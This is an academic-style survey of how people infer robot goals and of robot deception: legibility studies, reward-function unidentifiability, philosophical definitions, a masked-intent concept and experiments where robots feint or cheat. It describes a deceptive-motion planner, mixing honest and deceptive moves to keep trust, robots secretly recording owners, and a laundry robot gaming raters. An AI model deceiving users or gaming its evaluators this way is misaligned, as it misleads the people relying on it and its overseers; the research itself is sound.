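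The formula has a weakness that also matters in tasks other than reaching for bottles. It compares only the goals on a fixed list, and the cost of the path so far cancels out, so an absurd path doesn't count against any of them. A planner that maximises the score can therefore swing the hand further and further out. In a follow-up with 90 participants, however, those who saw a wildly exaggerated path were significantly more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one. They considered a goal outside the list when every goal on it fitted badly. To prevent such extreme paths, Dragan and Srinivasa set an upper limit on C.

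### Working alongside a legible robot

Legible motion has also helped people working with a robot in the same room. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone did the task with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which merely reaches the cup without hitting anything.

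In the test order, the two possible cups stood close together. Participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. Twelve preferred the legible robot overall. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion gave no advantage, as the theory implies.

The time taken to complete the order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some participants who had guessed correctly lost part of the time they had gained because they kept looking back at the robot to make sure. People can evidently identify a robot's goal early without being confident enough to act on it.

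The participants also revised what they thought they had expected. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some remembered the direct reach as having started towards the wrong cup, which it had not. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched the same motions without having to guess the goal, and they chose the direct reach as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. People seem to judge a movement as natural if it has been useful to them. Asking users afterwards whether a robot behaved as they expected may therefore reveal more about how easy it was to work with than about what they had expected.

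Researchers have since applied legibility to other tasks. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a user and a robot's software steer the robot together, and legible motion lets the user see which goal the software has inferred. This reduced users' effort by 27% in physical trials. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends the idea from single reaches to whole plans. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines what a robot in a hallway should make legible, comparing robots that signal where they are going with robots that signal on which side they will pass. The researchers expected the passing side to be more useful to someone walking towards the robot.

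In the reaching and tea-making experiments, the robot has one goal from a short list that the user knows, and it moves differently depending on the goal. A robot that also serves someone else's purposes may meet neither condition.

### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

Suppose the owner of a home robot thinks its goal is either "tidy the house" or "tidy the house and collect data to sell". She trusts the manufacturer, so she gives the first a prior of 0.95 and the second 0.05. On an ordinary day the robot folds the towels and loads the dishwasher. If it would do this with the same probability under either goal, say 0.8, multiplying each prior by 0.8 gives 0.76 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.95 and 0.05 again, so her beliefs don't change.

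The second day changes nothing either. After n ordinary days, both products contain the factor 0.8ⁿ, which cancels out however large n is. On these assumptions, a year of faultless tidying gives the owner no evidence about which goal her robot has, though she may well feel surer of the robot by then.

Then she finds the robot holding her bank statements up to its camera, one page at a time. The probability of this is perhaps 0.01 if the robot is only tidying, since it might be sorting papers, and say 0.5 if it is also collecting data. Multiplying these by her earlier probabilities for the two goals gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the probability that it is also collecting data is now 0.025 / 0.0345, or about 0.72. This single act has moved her odds from 19 to 1 against data collection to about 2.6 to 1 in favour, because it is 50 times as likely if the robot is also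 collecting data as it is if the robot is only tidying.

The argument about ordinary days depends on their being equally likely under both goals. Suppose instead that a robot collecting data would do something suspicious on one day in a hundred, and that a robot that only tidied never would. Each uneventful day would then be slight evidence against data collection, and after 100 of them its probability would have fallen from 0.05 to about 0.02. But a robot doesn't have to move differently to collect data. Its cameras are already running for navigation, and it can send the recordings over the home network at night. Its movements could therefore be equally likely under both goals, and the owner would need other evidence, such as a record of what the robot transmits.

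An owner who has never thought of the second goal is in a worse position. She has in effect given it a prior of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. The bank statements might make her think of it, just as the exaggerated reach made people think of "neither object". Ordinary tidying would not, because the goal she already has in mind explains it.

A strange movement can have several explanations. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand the observer didn't notice, such as posting a letter. Each explanation corresponds to a different version of their model. The observer has to work out the agent's goals while also judging how efficiently it pursues them. If a robot passes through the study on its way to the kitchen, it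 may be bad at navigating or it may have had something to do in the study.

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to automate the inference. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm takes a record of behaviour and searches for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem, with recognising that the exact reward function cannot be identified from behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour in a given environment. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does fits any behaviour, and doubling every reward does not change what the agent should do. The same behaviour can also be the best available under two substantively different reward functions.

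More data of the same kind does not remove the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed several common sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and found that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a source of data as partitioning all possible reward functions into groups. Every reward function in a group produces the same data, so a learning algorithm can at best find the right group.

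Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A robot whose rewards were all doubled, for example, would behave the same way in every house. The ambiguity matters when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the situations someone has observed but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose one robot is trained to keep the floor clear and another to put toys in the toy box. Both put the toys in the box when it is open and close by, but if somebody shuts the lid, the first might push them under the sofa. An owner who has only seen her robot with the box open cannot tell which one she has, however long she has watched it.

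People infer each other's goals every day by ruling out most of the possibilities before they start. Baker and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" and note that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what agents want and believe. People gain this knowledge about one another over a lifetime, but they have very little of it about household robots.

### What observers infer about learning robots

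A robot that is still learning is especially hard to understand because many of its movements are trial and error. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) used videos of simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning to study how people interpret such movements.

In a first study, nine people described their thoughts while they watched a character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. One participant inferred that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. A fall ended the attempt, so a controller trained only to reach the exit would also learn to avoid the holes. To an observer this would look like caution, and the participant mistook it for part of the objective.

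The second study had 34 participants and two simulated service robots. One learned to cross a room, cleaning up dirt and avoiding vases on the way, and the other learned to push a box of medication across a table towards a patient. Participants watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training and answered questions after each clip. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 statements about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning.

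Participants judged the robots' progress well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose from clip to clip, and they noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the other robot improved faster later. They were less accurate about why the robots improved. Some wrote that a robot was calculating the right path or had learned what furniture is, and one wrote that a robot had divided the room into four quadrants and explored them in turn. The cleaning robot's controller was a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It had no concept of furniture, so the robot would probably run into a vase moved onto its usual route. The researchers had given everyone a short introduction to reinforcement learning, but participants explicitly attributed machine-learning mechanisms to the robots in only eight cases.

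The results on goals need more caution than those on knowledge. Before the videos, Hilpert and colleagues told participants each robot's objectives and how the rewards worked, so answers such as "find the dirt and clean it" may simply repeat the briefing. They also asked what goals the robot had, which suggests that it had some, although a few participants answered that it seemed to have none. The study is more informative about what participants added to the briefing, such as standards of efficiency and accuracy, and the belief that the robots had memory and could reason. Nobody in either study met a physical robot, and about three quarters of the participants in the second were men.

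### Whether robots plan as people expect

To estimate how likely a movement is under each goal, an observer needs some idea of how the robot would move toward that goal. Inverse planning assumes that the robot would move roughly efficiently and that the observer shares its standard of efficiency. This assumption holds well for a dot on a screen. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same model of the observer to plan paths that hide a robot's goal. In its first study, all six participants, who were members of the public, drew a straight line when asked how the dot would normally move.

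It held less well for HERB. In the online experiment, people found HERB's supposedly predictable reach no more expected than its legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. Each had a different idea of what was efficient for a body like HERB's, so no single cost function could have made its movements predictable to all five. According to preliminary results that Dragan and Srinivasa cite, getting used to a robot's movements helps people predict them somewhat, but much less when the movements are unnatural.

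Many robots do not plan efficient movements. A common type of planner tries random arm positions and links those that avoid collisions until they form a path to the goal. The path can twist and double back for no reason connected with the goal. The functional motion in the tea-making study came from such a planner. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup, one thought it had "its own agenda", and another said it had "tricked me". People were inferring an intention to deceive from the result of random sampling. The study probably exaggerates how often this would happen, because the researchers deliberately picked the least legible of a small set of paths.

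None of these experiments used a humanoid trained on human demonstrations, of the kind companies are now developing for homes. Such a robot's goals could be easier to infer because it imitates how people move. It could also mislead its owner when it makes a familiar human movement that doesn't serve the purpose it would for a person.

A robot that plans well can still surprise its user if the two have different information. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. He doesn't know that the city has a metro, so he expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. He may be looking forward to both, but he doesn't mention them because he thinks they are unavoidable. The software's model of the city includes the metro, so it plans a route underground. If a robot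 led him to a metro station, he might conclude that it had misunderstood where he wanted to go. Tulli and colleagues propose that the software identify the stages the user may have thought unavoidable and ask about as few of them as possible. They evaluate the method in simulation, without human users.

Expectations of this kind also affect when people take control. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite evidence that people are much more likely to correct a robot by hand when its movement departs from what they consider optimal. In an earlier study of their own, people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Inverse planning may explain this. Someone who thinks a robot is highly competent in effect assumes a high β, so she takes even a small detour as a sign that it is heading for the wrong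 goal.

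## What counts as deception by a robot

In the tea-making study, one participant said the robot had "tricked me", although its planner had only connected random arm positions. The participant had a false belief about what the robot was doing, but that may not be enough for deception. Many philosophers also require that the deceiver intend to cause the false belief, and it is doubtful whether a robot can intend anything.

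### The standard definition

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why many philosophers find this too broad. By this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives anyone who believes it is red. In another example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief, and to know or believe that it is false.

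Deception covers much more than lying. A lie requires a statement, but someone can also deceive by wearing a wedding ring when unmarried, or by saying something true that suggests something false. A robot could therefore deceive by turning its head. Many philosophers also count causing someone to keep a false belief she would otherwise have lost, as when a robot reassures an owner who has begun to wonder about its camera. If nobody ends up with a false belief, the deception was only attempted.

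To meet the definition, a robot would have to believe that something is false and intend someone else to believe it. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, notes that most scholars think someone does a thing intentionally when they want to bring it about and know, or at least believe, that they are doing so. The script in the bedside robot that turns to the wall includes neither the desire nor the belief. Its rules link a raised palm to a head movement and contain nothing about what the user will think.

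Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* describes a harder case, a program that lets a robot hide from an enemy in one of three corridors. The program holds a table of what each search is worth to the seeker. If the robot hides in the left corridor, searching there is worth 10 and searching either of the others is worth −10. The program also works out the table as it would look to a seeker who found muddy tracks leading to the centre. In that "induced" table, searching the centre is worth 10. The program thus keeps separate records of what is true and what the seeker will think, and it chooses a false trail because the two differ.

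Whether this amounts to an intention depends on what counts as one. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* argues that intentions require consciousness, so present robots cannot intend to deceive. Under Dennett's intentional stance, a robot intends to deceive if ascribing that aim to it predicts its behaviour, as it does for the hiding robot. Most controllers in home robots, however, have no such model of what a user believes. If the standard definition applies to these robots at all, the deceiver is a human who designed or deployed them.

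### Deception without intention

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a person is deceived if a robot's looks and behaviour make her believe that it understands or loves her, whether or not anyone meant to deceive her. They criticise Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who see no deception in the use of Paro, the robot seal, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that the manufacturer had no such intention, but they say Paro still deceives people who come to think it is sentient.

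One of their examples is the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. Many residents take the doll for a living child, and may offer it food or let it have their bed for the night. The makers had designed the dolls as toys for children. Another example is the viceroy butterfly, which birds could safely eat but which has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible.

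The doll would look the same if nobody had ever taken it for a baby, but the viceroy has its markings because they fool birds, which were more likely to eat butterflies that looked less like monarchs. It therefore seems natural to say that the butterfly deceives birds and that the resident is mistaken about the doll, although neither the butterfly nor the doll intends anything. This suggests that deception requires a signal that exists, or persists, because it misleads, which is a weaker requirement than intention but a stronger one than a false belief.

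Robots can meet this weaker requirement. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved over many rounds of selection to signal falsely that they were near food. Sharkey and Sharkey object that humans had programmed the selection process and set up the conditions. This is a good reason to hold the humans responsible, but they had not programmed the robots to give the false signal.

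Wagner and Arkin use a definition from biology, in which deception is "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Arkin repeats it in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), but he also lists deception for the benefit of the deceived among his group's demonstrations, which fits the definition poorly. The definition also fits a home robot poorly, because the manufacturer may be the one who gains from a false signal.

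Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, denies that robots can deceive. He compares a robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. He argues that a human, whether the producer, distributor or owner, is always the author of what the robot does. In his view, this holds even if nobody could have predicted the robot's behaviour, because someone chose to build an unpredictable machine.

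Sætra's argument is convincing when a designer planned the deception. When nobody planned it, a human is still responsible for the user's false belief, but no human deceived her in the standard sense, which requires intent. People can be responsible for results they did not intend. Sharkey and Sharkey, for example, hold developers partly responsible for harmful deception that they should have foreseen, such as leading a child to believe that a robot pet is alive. It therefore helps to treat whether a robot deceived someone and who is responsible as separate questions.

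### Whether people say that a robot can lie

Ordinary people seem much less troubled by the question of intention. Kneer tested this in a single online experiment, analysing the answers of 333 people in the United States who read a scenario rather than meeting a robot. In the scenario, a hotel guest asks Ken, the receptionist, whether he can speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but he says that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In some versions the manager had just gone out, so Ken's statement was true by accident.

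When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Large majorities in every version said that Ken had intended to deceive the guest, but when the statement was true, more said this of the human than of the robot (about 97% against 78%, according to Kneer's regression). Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

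The story described what Ken "knows" and "thinks", so it gave participants a mental description of the robot, as the captions did in the study of Ellis in the kitchen. Participants still had to attribute the intention to deceive to the robot on their own. They could answer only yes or no, so they could not say that the robot had lied only in a figurative sense. Kneer cites related work in which people could choose "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of real knowledge for an artificial agent, and most did not. This makes a figurative reading less likely, but that work concerned knowledge, not intention.

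Popular opinion cannot settle whether robots have intentions, but it may affect who gets blamed. Kneer warns that if people blame a robot for lying, they may judge the humans who use it for deceptive marketing too leniently.

### A signal, a breached expectation and an ulterior end

Danaher's definition of robot deception does not require the robot to have a mind. He builds on work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who begin with human conversation. Each conversation has standing norms, or shared expectations about its purpose and rules. People usually expect the truth, but they may also expect kindness. Someone who responds to a friend's poem with "you must have put a lot of work into it" avoids giving an opinion but stays within the norms.

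Isaac and Bridewell argue that a speaker deceives when she breaks the standing norms to serve some other purpose, which they call an ulterior end. She can do this with a true statement, for instance by distracting someone with an irrelevant fact. They think robots should sometimes deceive for a greater good.

Their account covers speech, and Danaher extends it to gestures and appearance. On his definition, a robot deceives when it meets three conditions:

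1. It uses a signal, such as a statement or a human-like gesture.
2. The signal breaches the expectations that people usually attach to it, most often because it is false or misleading.
3. This serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party.

The third condition allows Danaher to count a manufacturer's trick as deception by the robot. It is also the hardest for a user to check, because she may discover that a gesture misled her without learning its purpose. Danaher does not apply the condition consistently. He calls the averted head "undeniably deceptive" because it violates people's expectations, and considers the ulterior motive only when he asks how bad the deception is.

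Danaher divides robot deception into three types according to what the signal is about. In **external state deception**, the robot gives a misleading signal about the world outside itself. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell her a treatment. In **superficial state deception**, it signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when a robot with no camera seems to look at someone. In **hidden state deception**, it uses a signal to conceal a capacity or state that it has. Danaher considers this type the worst and compares it to betrayal. His main example is the averted head. According to Rosero et al. (2024), people attribute hidden state deception more to the designers than to the robot.

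Critics often use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" instead, meaning the use of human-like looks or behaviour to mislead people about what a robot is or does. Danaher objects that this term conflates superficial and hidden state deception. A robot can pretend to see without hiding anything else. It can also hide a capacity without feigning one, by turning its working eyes away while another camera keeps recording.

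### Feigned feelings

The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". In her view, a companion robot that expresses concern tricks its user into thinking that their relationship is mutual. Danaher replies that such displays are usually not deception at all. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Danaher's partner can judge whether he loves her only from how he behaves.
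2. No other evidence overrides behaviour that is consistent and complete. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue, but nobody who saw their scans would conclude that their feelings were fake.
3. So if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it cares about someone, people are justified in treating its care as genuine when they decide how to act towards it. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. It concerns what counts as evidence of a feeling, not what a feeling is.
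4. A signal is deceptive only if it breaches the expectations attached to it, and coming from a robot is not in itself a breach.
5. A robot's display of feeling is therefore not deceptive merely because a robot produces it. It is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour.

The second step is the weakest. With another person, behaviour is nearly all the evidence there is, but an engineer can often examine what produced a robot's behaviour. When iCub made a sad sound at the climax of a film, a programmer had chosen the moment in advance, which seems to be better evidence about whether iCub was sad than the sound itself. Danaher could answer that the programming would also show up in iCub's behaviour, because iCub would make the sound at the wrong moment during a different film. But few users will run such tests, and until someone does, the display will seem consistent.

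Turkle's objection applies to the third step. She would say that however well the robot performs, it doesn't care about the user. Danaher answers that her objection relies on a hidden fact, since nobody can check whether a robot, or anyone else, really cares. They disagree about other minds in general, so facts about robots are unlikely to settle the dispute.

Sætra criticizes the division of deception into types, arguing that a robot cannot signal a trait it lacks without concealing one it has. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that holds its chin as if pondering a question hides that it could have answered at once. By this argument, feigned feelings are also hidden state deception, a type Danaher condemns.

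The pondering robot is a good example, because anyone with access to its logs could establish that it already had the answer. The empathy example is weaker, because it assumes that the robot has no empathy. If Danaher is right, nobody is entitled to assume this about a robot whose behaviour is consistent and complete. Sætra's argument therefore holds for checkable facts about the machine, but it does not refute ethical behaviourism.

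Some reactions to robots may involve no false belief. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, argue that a robot's emotional signals trigger immediate responses in people, and that these responses help the person and the robot coordinate, regardless of what the person believes. Sætra uses "partial deception" for a similar reaction, in which the user knows that she is dealing with a machine but cannot help responding as if it were alive. This is not deception on the standard definition, because she believes nothing false. It could still affect her safety if it made her less careful around the robot.

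### Two other classifications

Shim and Arkin, in *Other-Oriented Robot Deception*, sort cases into eight types by asking whether the robot deceives a human or something else, whether it does so for its own benefit or another's, and whether it uses its physical form or its behaviour. A robot that pretends to struggle with a sum so that a child will try harder deceives a human, for the child's benefit, through its behaviour. The averted head is harder to place because it probably benefits the manufacturer, if anyone, and the manufacturer is neither the robot nor the person it deceives.

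*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) ranks systems by how human they are presented as being.

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing human | A robot vacuum that does not speak |
| 1: transparent | Human-like features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" |
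| 2: implicit | Aims of its own, which it does not correct | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3: explicit | A self with feelings | A companion chatbot that says it misses its user |

A vacuum programmed to say "I love to vacuum!" would go straight from Level 0 to Level 3. If it added that robots cannot really love things, it would drop to Level 1. Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the standard for most uses. They would allow Level 2 for a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and Level 3 only when absolutely necessary, such as to prevent a suicide. They would require the user's informed consent at every level.

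The framework gives designers a simple way to check a robot's script. Its definition of deception is less clear, since Babel and colleagues call deception a deliberate act but also include human-like design that misleads people unintentionally. More importantly for safety, the levels do not account for the robot's purpose, so a silent vacuum that sent floor plans of its owner's home to advertisers would still be at Level 0.

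### Masked intent

In masked intent, a robot's signals lead users to a false belief about its objective or whose interests it serves. Danaher suggests asking a similar question in every case of robot deception, and he names the question after *Cyrano de Bergerac*. In the play, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano writes for him. A robot's user may likewise respond to signals that serve somebody else's purposes.

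Masked intent includes cases where nobody meant to mislead the user, because a user who acts on a false belief about a robot's goal faces the same danger either way. The false belief counts only if it comes from a signal that would ordinarily lead people to it, which excludes an owner who decides for no reason that her vacuum is spying on her. The signal must also result regularly from how someone designed, trained or presented the robot, rather than from a passing fault.

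Masked intent differs from an ordinary error. If a delivery robot relies on hour-old information and wrongly tells a resident that the lift is working, she has a false belief about the lift but not about what the robot is trying to do.

Secrecy differs from deception because it can leave someone with no belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia with one who wrongly thinks it is Riga. Some philosophers count hiding a fact as deception, but others say that it only leaves people ignorant. A manufacturer that refuses to publish what its robot optimises for is being secretive. The manufacturer masks the robot's intent only if the robot's appearance, speech or advertised role suggests that it optimises for something else.

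A robot's objective may be opaque without anyone hiding it, because even the engineers cannot tell what objective a trained network has learned. A user who knows that she doesn't know the objective can be careful around the robot. If its friendly manner wrongly convinces her that she does know, this becomes a case of masked intent.

Bluffing in a game does not violate the other players' expectations. A poker-playing robot might falsely signal that it holds a weak hand, but its opponents expect bluffs and know that it is trying to win. That would not excuse the robot for also recording their faces for the casino's marketing department.

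A robot that feigns an emotion misrepresents its inner state, which can also mislead people about its objective. Babel and colleagues describe a study in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one condition, it said that using its guess would make it happy. A participant who believed this might have thought she was doing the robot a kindness, when the researchers had scripted the line to change her answer.

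### Four cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the same events.

| Case | Intention required | False belief enough | Danaher's three conditions | Masked intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averted head with a running camera | Only if someone planned it | Yes | Only if it serves an ulterior end | Yes |
| Robot that hides its top speed | Yes, by its designers | Yes | Yes | Not in itself |
| Malfunction that looks like a trick | No | Yes | No | No |
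| Trained controller that misleads without a plan | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

Suppose a robot turns its head away from its owner while its chest camera keeps running. If the manufacturer added the head movement so that owners would relax in front of the camera, the people who decided this are using the robot to deceive her. But if separate teams were responsible for the head and the camera, and neither had the other's work in mind, nobody intended her false belief. On the standard definition, the robot has then misled her without anyone deceiving her. The case may also fail Danaher's third condition if the robot uses the images only to avoid furniture and then deletes them. Masked intent covers both versions, because in each the owner undresses in front of a running camera, thinking the robot turned its head to give her privacy.

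Suppose a humanoid can run, but its designers have it tell owners that it can only walk, so as not to frighten them. This is hidden state deception, and because the designers intend it, it meets even the standard definition. The owner is wrong about what the robot can do but may be right about what it is trying to do, so its intent is not masked. Her mistake could still be dangerous if it leads her to let a child play in the robot's path. If the robot walked slowly but made no claim about its limit, it would probably not be deceiving her, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit does not deceive anyone about her car's top speed.

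Suppose a robot holds out a glass of water, and a faulty sensor makes it pull its hand back just as its owner reaches for the glass. She thinks the robot is teasing her. Her belief is false and the robot's behaviour caused it, so the robot deceived her if we take Sharkey and Sharkey's account literally. This is a good reason to doubt that causing a false belief is enough for deception. The fault serves no purpose, and the hand would have moved the same way if nobody had misread it. But if the manufacturer found the fault and kept it because buyers enjoyed being teased, the robot would be deceiving them, since their misreading would be the reason the movement persisted.

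Suppose developers train a robot to fold laundry and reward it whenever a human rater approves a photograph of the result. The controller learns to lay one neatly folded towel on top of a crumpled heap. Since nobody planned this, the standard definition of deception applies only if the controller itself can intend to deceive. Danaher allows that sophisticated robots might learn deceptive goals of their own. But a trained controller normally runs without calculating any reward, so it is unclear whether this one has an ulterior goal.

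The raters' false belief still explains the robot's behavior, since the trick would have earned no reward if they had looked under the top towel. The viceroy's markings have the same kind of explanation. An owner who watches the robot work will think it is trying to fold her laundry, when it is actually aiming for a pile that looks folded from above. Its intent is masked from her, and its developers may share her false belief.

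## Experiments in which robots mislead people

Researchers can test whether a robot can give people false beliefs without first settling the definition of deception. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and Rossi searched two scientific databases for experiments that used a robot programmed to deceive the participants. They found 16 studies from 2010 to 2023, with 2,663 participants in total.

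In these studies, deception often lowered trust, but it also made some games more engaging and some robots seem more intelligent. Esposito and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. They did not combine the results in a meta-analysis, because the studies measured too many different things.

The 2,663 participants were also spread unevenly across the 16 studies. One study, about robots that justify their actions by citing desires, had 1,565 of them, and an online driving study had another 341. Eight of the studies had 48 participants or fewer.

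### Movement that hides a goal

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan and colleagues turned legible motion round. Their planner uses the same model of the observer as the legibility formula, but it looks for the path that makes the robot's true goal, G*, seem as unlikely as possible for as long as possible. It minimises

∫ P(G* | path up to t) dt

If there are only two possible goals, this is the same as maximising the probability of the other one, the decoy.

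In the earlier example, a robot reached straight for a pill bottle on its right, with a glass on its left, and the observer gave the bottle an average probability of about 0.67. If the hand first swings left towards the glass, the observer might give the bottle probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 after one, two and three seconds, an average of about 0.27. For most of the movement, the observer would be fairly confident that the robot was reaching for the glass.

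Dragan and colleagues also asked six members of the public and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen. In 67% of the public's drawings, the dot exaggerated its movement towards the decoy before turning to its true goal. In 14% it alternated between moving towards one goal and the other. In about 5% it took an ambiguous path up the middle and turned towards its goal only at the end. The planner can produce all three types of path. It maximises the probability of the decoy for an exaggerated path and keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible for an ambiguous one. For a switching path, it maximises the probability of whichever goal the dot is supposed to suggest at that moment.

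To compare the three, the researchers showed each of 313 people online one video of the dot that stopped at one of six points. Each person named the goal the dot seemed to be heading for and rated their confidence. Exaggerated paths misled people most, followed by ambiguous and then switching ones, and all the differences were statistically significant. The ambiguous path ran straight up the middle and gave no evidence for either goal, yet a surprising number of people were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of them.

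The method also worked for a robot arm with seven joints. When 120 people watched videos of the arm reaching for one of two bottles, the exaggerated path misled far more viewers than the direct one. Some reasoned as inverse planning predicts, saying that the first part of the movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. Even when the arm turned towards its true goal, some kept their first guess and decided that it was only adjusting its angle.

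Twelve people then played against the arm in person. They had to work out which of two bottles it was about to grab and take that bottle first. The arm reached directly for a bottle in two practice rounds, then used a deceptive path. Afterwards, the players rated it a better adversary than before but less trustworthy. Seven thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, three attributed the detour to the mechanics of the arm, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. One player who considered the trick intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

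If there are two possible goals and a robot always points people towards the decoy, they soon learn to choose the other one. Dragan and colleagues therefore modelled the interaction as a zero-sum game and worked out how often a robot should mislead someone over many rounds.

| | Robot moves legibly | Robot moves deceptively |
|---|---|---|
| Person believes the movement | Person wins | Robot wins |
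| Person assumes the opposite | Robot wins | Person wins |

If the robot deceives with probability p, a person who always trusts its movements is right with probability 1 − p, and one who always assumes the opposite is right with probability p. Unless p is ½, one of these strategies beats chance, so the robot does best by deceiving at random half the time.

The researchers tried this online with 51 people, who watched the dot for six rounds. In each round, participants guessed its goal halfway through and then saw where it went. One group saw only exaggerated paths and another saw only ambiguous ones. The third group saw an exaggerated path in the first round, when they had no reason to expect a trick, and then a mixture of exaggerated and legible paths.

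In the first round, the exaggerated path misled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path misled about 40%. By the sixth round, the group that had seen only exaggerated paths had begun to catch on, and the ambiguous path misled significantly more people. Over all six rounds, the mixture was the most deceptive. People in that group still tended to believe the dot in the last round, although it had misled them in three of the previous five. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so this is tentative, but it suggests that a robot can keep people's trust by moving honestly some of the time.

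Esposito and colleagues describe two further experiments with robots that feinted during games. In de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, 78 players had more fun with the deceptive robot and were more inclined to think it wanted to win. In Ayub, Morales and Banerjee's experiment, 60 players found deceptive movement more entertaining and more intelligent but trusted the robot less.

A robot can also mislead people about what its body can do. Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito (2010) had a robot move more slowly than it could and then suddenly speed up. Their 20 participants felt more outwitted by the robot after this and found its movement less predictable. This is hidden state deception, as when a humanoid conceals that it can run. But the result could be due to surprise rather than deception, since a robot that sped up because of a fault would also have seemed unpredictable and might also have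 left people feeling outwitted.

### Cheating, conspiring and teasing

In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale had 73 students play rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot called Nico. *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, a set of lecture slides by Hart, one of the researchers, describes three versions of the game, each with 20 rounds. In the first, the robot played fairly. In the second, it announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. In the third, it made the same false announcements but also changed its hand to the winning symbol. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

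Students thought the robot was malfunctioning when it announced a false result, but they called it cheating when the robot changed its hand. They also used more active verbs to describe the hand-changing robot, treated it as something that wanted to win and acted to do so, and judged its character more harshly. They found the fair game boring and were more engaged when the robot cheated.

Goal inference offers an explanation. A robot might announce the wrong winner because it wants to win, or because it has misread the player's hand. An innocent reason for changing its own hand after seeing the player's is much harder to think of. All three false announcements favoured the robot, whereas a genuine fault would presumably have favoured the player some of the time, but the students who heard them do not seem to have given this much weight. People may therefore take longer to suspect a robot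 that misleads them by what it says than one that does so by an obvious action. Subtle movements can escape blame too, as they did with the players who explained away the arm's detour.

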